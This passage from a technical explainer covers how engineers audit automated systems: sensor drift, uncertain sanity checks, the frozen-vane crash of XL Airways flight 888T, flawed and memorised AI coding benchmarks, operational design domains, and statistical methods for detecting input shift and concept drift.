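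A reference measurement should reveal the periodic drift, although Hong did not test one. The comparison needs no world model, and an independent velocity sensor accurate to 0.1 would easily reveal an error that swings between −0.5 and 0.5. The differences average to zero over a full cycle, so the test should use their absolute values or squares. The intervals between comparisons should be irregular, because the drift could be zero at every check if the checks came every 50 steps. For Hopper at ε = 0.05, the comparison would also have to come within 25 steps and leave enough time to act on the result.

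The paper is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, and the drift was an artificial error added to simple simulated robots. Hong gives no figures for how much the periodic drift disturbed the robots' walking, so some of the missed drift may have been harmless.

In Hong's experiments, the CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong concludes that such tests are "fundamentally unsuited" to this signal because the prediction errors are not steady over time. The warning is fair, since a CUSUM adds up deviations and a wandering baseline can therefore look just like a fault. But Hong does not report the settings, so it is hard to tell whether a larger allowance, or a baseline that follows the robot's movement, would have worked.

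### When the camera degrades

A degraded camera is harder to audit, because subtracting a single number won't correct its error. A program that detects people in images gives each candidate a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), Becker, Weiss and Hübner degraded photographs in 17 ways, including blur, noise, weather effects and pixelation, and ran the same detector on all of them. The threshold that best balanced missed people against false detections was about 0.27 for clean images and about 0.05 for pixelated ones. A threshold chosen on clean images and left unchanged therefore misses many people in degraded ones.

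The researchers also trained a monitor that uses the detector's internal signals on a single image to estimate how well the detector performs at each threshold, without knowing who is in the picture. The monitor worked surprisingly well, but using it to choose thresholds improved detection only slightly. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, the clean-image threshold averaged 0.641 and the thresholds chosen by the monitor averaged 0.660. The best fixed threshold for each kind of degradation would have averaged 0.662. The degradations were artificial, and most of the tests used kinds the monitor had seen in training.

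### Sanity constraints between quantities

Engineers often lack both a second instrument and a good model but still know how certain quantities must relate. For example, an electricity meter's running total can't fall, and if each household in a set has an electrical plug, there should be at least as many plugs as households. Rules like these, called sanity constraints, can catch faults that leave every value in range.

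Widely used data validation tools, such as Great Expectations and Deequ, let engineers write such rules and check them automatically. Stolte, Sadeh and colleagues, who published their own checking framework in 2025, write in *SOUND* that these tools assume the data are exact and complete. When data are uncertain or sparse, a yes-or-no answer can be misleading. For example, a reading of 181 with an error of about 10 either way does not prove that the true value is above a limit of 180.

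SOUND deals with this by testing the constraint many times on slightly altered copies of the data:

1. The program takes the readings in question, such as all those from the last minute, and changes each one by a random amount that reflects its uncertainty. For a group of readings, it also draws at random which ones to include, so that a conclusion from only three readings counts for less.
2. It checks whether the altered copy satisfies the constraint, and counts passes and failures.
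3. From the counts, it calculates a range for the probability p that the constraint holds. After s passes and f failures, its belief about p follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, and it takes the interval that contains p with 95% credibility.
4. If the whole interval is above 0.5, the constraint is satisfied, and if the whole interval is below 0.5, it is violated. Otherwise the program draws another copy.
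5. If there is still no answer after a maximum number of copies, such as 100, the result is inconclusive.

If glucose must be at most 180 and a reading is 150 with a standard deviation of 10, nearly every altered copy passes. After five passes in a row, the interval begins at about 0.54 and the program stops. If the reading is 179 with the same uncertainty, only about 54% of copies pass. With 54 passes in 100 copies, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.63, so the result is inconclusive. An inconclusive result is useful to an auditor because it means someone should get better data before deciding anything.

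Stolte and colleagues tried SOUND on household electricity data and on measurements from a space telescope that observes gamma rays. In the telescope data, 27.8% of SOUND's results were inconclusive, and an ordinary check would have given a definite answer in those cases. Where SOUND reached a conclusion, the ordinary check agreed with 63.4% of its passes and only 16.1% of its violations. They call these figures the accuracy of the ordinary check, but the figures measure agreement with SOUND, and nobody knew independently which answers were right. Checking reduced the speed of the electricity pipeline by about 5% and the telescope pipeline by about 24%.

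When a constraint changes from satisfied to violated, SOUND compares the data just before and after the change. It checks, for example, whether the violation would disappear if the later readings were as precise as the earlier ones. For one of the telescope constraints, it attributed about 28% of these changes to data quality, almost always to a change in the readings' uncertainty. If the values themselves seem to have changed, the program looks for a matching change in earlier stages of the pipeline to narrow down where the fault entered.

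One of the constraints is meant to catch a frozen feed by requiring that recent readings are not all identical. This test does not work well with SOUND's method, because adding random errors to identical readings makes them differ, and the frozen feed passes. This may be why the ordinary check agreed with only 7.1% of SOUND's passes on this constraint in the telescope data. A test for freezing should use the raw readings.

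A check for unchanging readings also needs to allow for how coarse the instrument is. If a meter counts whole kilowatt-hours and an appliance draws 100 watts, the display correctly shows the same number for ten hours.

### When two of three sensors fail together

Aircraft designers often fit three sensors for one quantity, so that a computer can ignore one that disagrees with the other two. This protects against any single fault. But if two sensors fail in the same way, the computer ignores the good one, as the aviation website Satcom Guru (2019) points out.

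If sensor failures are independent, at least two of three sensors should almost never fail on the same flight. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, the chance is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects several sensors at once. Such a failure occurs on about one flight in 10,000, or 100 in a million, which makes a double failure more than 30 times as likely. Adding a fourth sensor would hardly help, because the shared cause might affect that one too.

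On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems during the flight. The A320 has three small vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The flight computers normally keep a pilot from reaching that angle.

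Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without protecting the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, describe in *Hands across the sea* how water got into the sensor housings and froze during the cruise, stopping two of the three vanes. These two stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report. Both values are normal for cruising flight and they were only half a degree apart, so they would have passed both a range check and a comparison with each other.

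At about 4,000 feet, the crew tested the stall protection by slowing the aircraft and waiting for the computers to intervene. They did not, because two sensors still indicated a small angle. The third sensor was working and set off a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain added thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position, and he did not move it back by hand. The nose rose above 50 degrees and he lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

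Ice was only part of the cause. The pilots had no training for this kind of flight, and they improvised after air traffic control refused some of their manoeuvres. Airbus's manual required an altitude of at least 10,000 feet for the low-speed check. It also told crews to expect the system under test to fail, and to decide beforehand how they would stop the test. The crew was in effect auditing the protection, but had no safe way out if it failed.

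A test for frozen sensors might have found the fault. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose considerably while two vanes stayed where they were. A working vane also hardly moves in steady cruise, so the test is most useful when speed or pitch is changing. A computer can also estimate the angle from other instruments, such as those that measure speed and acceleration, and that estimate would not have frozen with the vanes.

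Two stuck sensors can also trigger the protection when the aircraft is flying normally. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describe an Airbus A321 that went into a descent its pilots had not commanded after a fault in these sensors. It landed safely, but at a lower altitude the pilots would have had less room to recover. The US Department of Transportation has since published a rule that requires aircraft of this family to have new flight-control computers, whose monitoring is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

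### Test sets as instruments

The benchmarks that companies use to test AI models are measuring instruments too. A benchmark score is a reading of a model's true ability at some task, and it can be wrong in most of the ways that a sensor reading can.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems and remove those they found unclear or unfair. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

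At least six engineers had re-examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's older models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem's description. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. In one of these problems, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

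The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that the model found hard. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, already close to that limit.

Some models knew details of the problems or their solutions before being tested. Both are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or problem descriptions in detail. Google's model needed only a problem's ID to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone.

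Flawed tests lower the score while memorised answers raise it, so the two errors partly cancel and you can't tell much about either from a believable total. The errors also change over time. Newer models may have seen more of the answers, so a rising score can reflect more memorisation as well as a better model.

OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so its verdict deserves some caution. But the flaws it describes also lower its own models' scores, and the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, also labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

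OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

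The replacement benchmark had errors for one of the same reasons as the original. Both take their problems from the history of real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change and settle the details in long discussions that the model has no access to. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models.

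## Checking that the system is still in the setting it was built for

A system with accurate sensors and clean data can still do harm if people use it in a setting where its makers never tested it. Domain integrity means that the system is still being used in the setting, on the population and for the task it was validated for. To check this, an auditor needs a written description of that domain and a way to detect when the system is being used outside it.

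### How engineers write a domain down

For self-driving vehicles, the description is called an operational design domain. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it sets out the conditions in which a driving system is meant to function, including the surroundings, place, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a shuttle's domain might be a set of mapped streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) states that a fallback has to take over if the vehicle can no longer meet the requirements of its domain.

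Medical devices are intended for a particular population. Medtronic, for example, allows automatic dosing on its 780G pump only for people within certain ranges of age and insulin need. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone, has a permitted task. An online shop might allow its agent to refund individual customers up to £100 for orders from the last 90 days.

A program can easily check the £100 limit, but many other conditions are hard to turn into numbers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, says that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain and have to rely on examples. Limits written for the whole aircraft may also differ from the limits that matter to the model. For example, an engineer might specify a minimum visibility, while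 the model's accuracy depends on how clearly the runway stands out from the wet ground beside it.

### Leaving the domain with every input in range

The system may not measure the condition that has changed. Doctors recommend a different glucose range during pregnancy, but a glucose sensor can't detect that a user is pregnant, and the readings may all look ordinary.

A new combination of inputs can also take a system outside its domain. Suppose an employee uses the shop's agent to settle a dispute with a wholesaler in twenty payments of £90. Each payment is below the limit, but the agent is no longer refunding individual customers.

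The model may also be unprepared for conditions that the written domain includes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that a model learns only an approximation of its domain, which leaves parts of the domain uncovered. For example, a vehicle's domain might include both rain and darkness, while its training recordings contain plenty of each but hardly any rainy nights.

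Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that a system could notify its operator when it reaches the edge of its domain, but they warn that the edge "could be difficult to detect". One reason is that conditions combine in too many ways to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Larwood et al. also suggest validating the system somewhat beyond the conditions it is expected to meet, although they call validating such domains an open research question.

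Engineers often compare a sample of recent inputs with a reference sample from the period when the system was known to work, testing whether different inputs have become more or less common. Such a change is called input shift, or a change in P(X), where X stands for the inputs.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two samples on a single numerical feature, such as age. For every value x, the program calculates the share of each sample at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

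D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients used to be 50 or younger, now 45% are, and no other age cutoff gives a larger gap. Then D = 0.15. For two samples of n patients each, chance alone produces a D above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. With 100 patients in each sample, that threshold is 0.19, so the test does not flag the change. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is 0.06, so it does. With a million in each, the test would flag a change of 0.2 percentage points, although a change that small would rarely matter.

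The population stability index measures the size of a shift instead of testing whether chance could explain it. The engineer divides the feature into bins and compares the old share pᵢ of each bin with the new share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

If two bins go from 50% and 50% to 70% and 30%, then

PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so 0.17 is moderate. The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten equally full bins and 100 cases in each sample, chance alone gives an average index of roughly 0.18.

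### Comparing whole samples

Both methods can miss a complete change in how features relate to each other. Suppose an online shop records whether each order's billing address is in Britain and whether its delivery address is.

| Billed in Britain | Delivered in Britain | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| No | No | 50% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 50% |

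A fraud model uses two features: whether an order is billed in Britain and whether it is delivered there. The two answers used to agree on every order and now disagree on every order. Half the orders are still billed in Britain and half are still delivered there, so the stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are both zero for each feature, even though the model's training data contained no orders like the new ones.

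Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. The engineer chooses a measure of similarity between two records, and the program averages it over pairs within the old sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs with one record from each:

MMD² = average within old + average within new − 2 × average between old and new

In the shop example, the similarity between two orders is e^(−d), where d is the number of answers on which they differ. Within the old sample, half the pairs are identical (similarity 1) and half differ on both answers (similarity 0.135), so the average similarity is 0.568. The new sample has the same average. An old order and a new one always differ on exactly one answer, so their similarity is 0.368. The result is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, whereas two samples with the same mix of orders would give about zero.

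To test whether chance could explain a result, the program pools the two samples, splits the records at random into two new groups and recalculates MMD. It repeats this perhaps 999 times. If very few of the random splits give a value as large as the original one, the samples probably differ.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, then test it on records it has not seen, split equally between old and new. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 200 test records, it would score above about 56% by chance only one time in twenty. In the shop, a classifier that checks whether the two addresses agree would be right every time. The choice of classifier matters, because a simple logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, would learn nothing from these orders.

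### Why these tests raise so many false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a company tests 200 features every day, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day, and people soon stop reading them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. At a level of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, the company would get a false alarm about once every 20 days. But the stricter level also makes real shifts harder to detect. With 1,000 records in each sample, the smallest gap that triggers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rises from about 0.06 to 0.095. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm.

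*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports tests with this correction on fraud data. The inputs shifted and the fraud rate changed moderately, but the model's performance did not drop significantly in any later period. Retraining the model after every input alarm would have brought little benefit here.

The tests also assume that records are independent, which is often untrue of machine data. A sensor on a milling machine can send 1,000 readings during a single cut, each close to the one before. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the 1,000 readings carry roughly as much information about the average as 53 independent ones. A test that treats them as 1,000 independent readings will flag ordinary differences between cuts as drift.

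Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, proposes adjusting the reference data before running the test, and reports that this reliably detected drift in a study of tool wear. In another case study, of a pigment production line, the data varied so much from batch to batch that he used a different approach, with automatic retraining.

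An engineer can also reduce the problem by taking one summary value from each cut or batch and comparing only similar ones, such as cuts in the same metal. This makes the sample much smaller, so the test takes longer to detect a real change.

### Should people watch the inputs or the performance?

An auditor who knows the true outcomes can count the model's mistakes, but outcomes often come late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may not find out that a borrower has defaulted until months after it made the loan. They add that engineers therefore watch the inputs, even though input shift is only weakly related to lost performance.

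The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test of drift detection. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They trained a model to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and took the correct answers from software that reads radiologists' reports. Their drift detector used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier period, based on both a compressed version of each image and the model's outputs.

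Kore and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave, while the drift detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, with a delay. They conclude that performance is a poor indicator of drift and that hospitals should also monitor the inputs.

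The result is weaker evidence against performance monitoring than it seems. AUROC depends on how the model ranks images, so it need not change when a finding becomes more common. The list of findings also dates from before the pandemic, so the score could not show whether the model recognised COVID-19 as a new disease. It did show that the model was still about as good at its original task. The detector's p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, so some of its alarms may have been false.

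In a second set of experiments, the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients in samples of 4,000 images. The detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase to detect a rise in patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. Detection was also harder with smaller samples. When they added men to samples of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, and even with 4,000 images it took a 40% increase in men to set off the alarm. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

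Overall averages also hid changes in performance. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more. Monitoring each finding's score separately is noisy and again produces too many alarms.

Input monitoring can help even when people do check outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 90% male patients, and its model's alerts are false for 8% of men and 20% of women. Staff check a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women and find 9.2% false alerts, under the hospital's limit of 10%. If the population changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the same sampling plan still gives 9.2%. An alarm on the inputs would tell the staff to change their sample. (The example is adapted from one by Kore and colleagues, whose percentages don't quite add up.)

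### Detectable shift and harmful shift

The argument against relying on inputs is that a real, large shift in them can be harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by constructing changes that could not affect a model's answers.

An image model turns each picture into a long list of internal numbers and calculates its outputs from weighted sums of them. If an output is a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 changes the internal numbers but not the output. Researchers made changes of this kind, in three sizes, to two public chest X-ray models, each with 1,024 internal numbers. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on a compressed version of the internal numbers flagged all six cases. The same test on the outputs flagged none, which was correct because the outputs had not changed.

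They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. To measure harm, they mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what was true. Predicting this harm from the size of the change in the internal numbers was no more accurate than assuming the average harm seen under other kinds of alteration. Predicting it from the change in the average output probability was much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.007 compared with 0.015.

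The test on the internal numbers can miss changes as well as raise extra false alarms. In two further models, the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs, and this test missed all six cases while the test on the outputs caught the four larger ones. The best signal also depended on the kind of harm. Changes in the internal numbers best predicted a fall in AUROC.

The first two models had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept the models anyway and disclosed this. The two further models scored above 0.76 and gave the same result for the harmless changes.

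### Alarms for harmful shift only

Some recent methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts without needing any true outcomes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, D3M, which relies on disagreement between models. Models that fit the training data about equally well should give similar answers for familiar cases, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

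1. During training, the program learns a range of plausible versions of the model's last layer, not just one.
2. Before deployment, it draws many versions from this range and applies them to familiar cases. It records how often the version that disagrees most with the main model does so, and repeats this on many samples to learn the normal range.
3. In use, it makes the same calculation on new cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values.

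Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models worse: heart disease data from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. With 50 new cases and a false alarm rate of about 10%, the methods detected the shift in the following share of trials:

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
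| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |

On the photographs, the classifier and MMD had detection rates no higher than their false alarm rates. Detectron usually did better than D3M, but it needs the original training data and further training while the system is in use, which a hospital may not be able to allow for privacy reasons. D3M was also inconsistent. On the heart disease data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

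The more useful result for an auditor comes from hospital records, where models predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms, while other methods raised more. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, its accuracy fell and all the methods raised alarms.

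The guarantees for D3M assume that cases are independent and that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the plausible versions share. For example, if no version has learned that a new treatment lowers the risk of death, the versions may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Adding a few true outcomes

An auditor who can get a small number of true outcomes needs weaker assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the outcomes of many cases, and use the true ones to correct its guesses. In its simplest form:

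estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by guesses + (true error − error judged by guesses, both on labelled cases)

Suppose the guesses give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with known outcomes, they give 9% when the true rate is 12%. The guesses are therefore about 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

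The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerance. In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is high for a system whose alarm might stop a service.

One test of the monitor used an image classifier, with noise gradually added to the pictures. Each time step had one image with a true label and 15 without labels. The error passed its limit at step 600, and the monitor raised the alarm at about step 760. A monitor using only the true labels raised it at about step 800, and one using no labels never did. In a test on a language model answering questions, the error passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with guessed labels and about step 530 with only true labels.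 Guessed labels therefore brought the alarm forward by about 30 to 40 steps, which is helpful, but it still came about 160 to 220 steps after the error passed its limit.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 200 steps and then rises to 20%, and the limit is 15%. The average takes another 200 steps to reach the limit, even if every error is known. A system that has worked well for years could fail for a long time before its average reached the limit.

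### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm signals that something may be wrong, but an engineer deciding whether to withdraw a system also needs an estimate of how badly it is doing. Importance weighting produces this estimate from old cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to those that resemble cases that have become common.

Suppose a music service has a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Half of the subscribers are active, and the model is right for 95% of them. The other half are inactive, and it is right for 75% of them, so its overall accuracy is 85%. Now 30% of subscribers are active and 70% are inactive. Reweighting the two accuracies by these new shares gives an expected overall accuracy of 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%.

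The estimate is correct if users have become less active. But a fault that stores zero activity for 20 of every 100 users, even though those 20 are active, could produce the same records. The model predicts that these users will leave, and if only 5% do, it is wrong about the other 95%. Its true accuracy is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% + 0.2 × 5% = 67%, while the estimate is still 81%.

Leest and colleagues tested this problem on public data from a music streaming service. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same while the records changed. As a baseline, they simply assumed that the model's F1 score had not changed. The average errors in the estimated score were:

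| What changed | Baseline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data went missing for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only when its assumption about the cause is right. When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

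Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the data pipeline, for example whether a program failed to match users to their activity. Engineers can then reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes, adjust for the change in the population, and measure how the model performs. The same test estimates how much accuracy a repair would recover, so engineers can repair the most damaging fault first. In experiments with simulated faults, treating pipeline faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates. The approach depends on what the pipeline records, so a fault in an unmonitored part can still look like a change in the users.

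No method that works without outcomes can detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome (concept drift) if the inputs themselves stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a direct test in which such a change left all the label-free measures unchanged.

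## Checking that the signals still predict the outcome

An automated system acts on cues, inputs it can measure now, because they have predicted an outcome that becomes clear only later. Concept drift is a change in this relationship, written P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome Y given the inputs X. Usage varies, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls this "real drift" and uses "concept drift" for input shift as well.

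Psychologists studied the same problem much earlier. Egon Brunswik, who worked from the 1920s to the 1950s, argued that people infer things like distance from imperfect cues and never perceive them directly. He defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the thing it stands for, and distinguished this from how heavily a person relies on the cue. In his terms, concept drift changes a cue's validity while the system keeps relying on it as heavily as before.

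Suppose an online shop sells gift cards, and its software flags every order from an account less than a day old. Suppose also that 10% of orders come from such accounts, and that 60% of these are fraudulent, compared with 1% of the rest. Then some of the thieves switch to stolen older accounts, while a promotion brings in just as many honest new customers. New accounts still place 10% of orders, but only 20% of those orders are now fraudulent, and the fraud rate among the rest has risen to about 5.4%.

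| Per 1,000 orders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 60 | 20 |
| Not flagged but fraudulent | 9 | 49 |
| All fraudulent orders | 69 | 69 |
| Share of fraud caught | 87% | 29% |

The correlation between the cue and fraud has dropped from 0.70 to 0.17, but the mix of accounts, the number of alerts and the overall fraud rate of 6.9% haven't changed. Counting total fraud doesn't reveal the drop, even though the count uses true outcomes. To detect it, the shop has to match each order's outcome to its cue.

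### Why no test on the inputs can detect this

The match in the example is unusually neat, but the argument behind it holds for any number of cues. Take any test that uses only the inputs, or things calculated from them, such as a fixed model's scores and its confidence. How often the test raises an alarm then depends only on P(X). If P(X) stays the same,

P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

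so the test "detects" the change exactly as often as it raises a false alarm. A cleverer test or a larger sample makes no difference.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) gives a version that also covers small changes in the inputs. A test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new batches of inputs, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 5%, no test on the inputs can detect the change more than 15% of the time.

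Sanderink illustrates this with batches of 10,000 small photographs. An average of predicted errors separated damaged images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only the correct answers changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, equivalent to guessing. That result follows from the argument, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works.

Because of the same limit, each of the label-free accuracy estimates described earlier depended on an assumption about what caused the change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, accuracy on the new data can be estimated only if the assumptions determine a single new P(Y|X).

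Some researchers have reported detecting drift reliably without labels. The method in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) counts the cases that fall where a classifier is uncertain, and in the paper's tests it raised far fewer false alarms than methods that monitor the features. The proof still holds, because this count is calculated from the inputs. The method works when the inputs change at the same time as their meaning. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors generally assume the two often change together. That assumption may be fair for a worn machine, but it is poor for thieves, who have a reason to make their orders look ordinary.

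### What twenty labels can do

Checking a few true outcomes is enough to detect the change in the shop. Suppose staff pick 20 flagged orders at random and ask each cardholder whether they placed the order. Staff should find about 12 frauds before the change and about 4 afterwards. If they raise an alarm at seven or fewer frauds, the chance of an alarm is about 2% if nothing has changed and about 97% after the change.

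Twenty labels work so well because the staff take them from flagged orders, where the change in the fraud rate is large. Among unflagged orders the rate rises only from 1% to 5.4%, so similar performance takes about 200 checks, with an alarm at six or more frauds. The shop still needs to check unflagged orders because thieves may invent a method that involves only old accounts. Flagged orders could then stay 60% fraudulent while fraud among the others triples to 3%. The share of fraud caught would fall from 87% to about 69%, and no sample of flagged orders would reveal the drop.

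The two samples together also give an estimate of the damage. If 4 of 20 flagged orders are fraudulent and 11 of 200 others are, the shop is catching roughly

(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.055) ≈ 29%

of its fraud. With so few cases the estimate is rough, but nobody would confuse it with 87%.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

How well a sample works also depends on how the change happens. In sudden drift, the new relationship replaces the old one at a single moment. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes gradual drift, in which the old and new relationships coexist while the new one becomes more common, from incremental drift, in which the relationship moves smoothly through intermediate stages. In recurring drift, an old relationship returns, often with the seasons.

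The thieves could have switched accounts overnight, for example after a guide appeared online. If they switched gradually, 40% of flagged orders would be fraudulent at the halfway point, and the sample of 20 would raise an alarm only about 42% of the time. The shop could check more orders or pool several weeks of checks.

If the pattern returned every December, a yearly check in June would always miss it. A shop that retrained its software on December's orders could also make the software perform worse in January. Checks therefore need to cover a full cycle, and keeping the old results helps staff recognise a pattern they have seen before.

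### Detectors that follow the error rate

When every case eventually gets a label, a program can watch the model's mistakes continuously. João Gama and colleagues published the best-known method, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in 2004. After n labelled cases with an error rate p, the program calculates the standard error

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The method stores the values of p and the standard error s from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by more than twice the stored s, and signals drift when the excess reaches three times the stored s.

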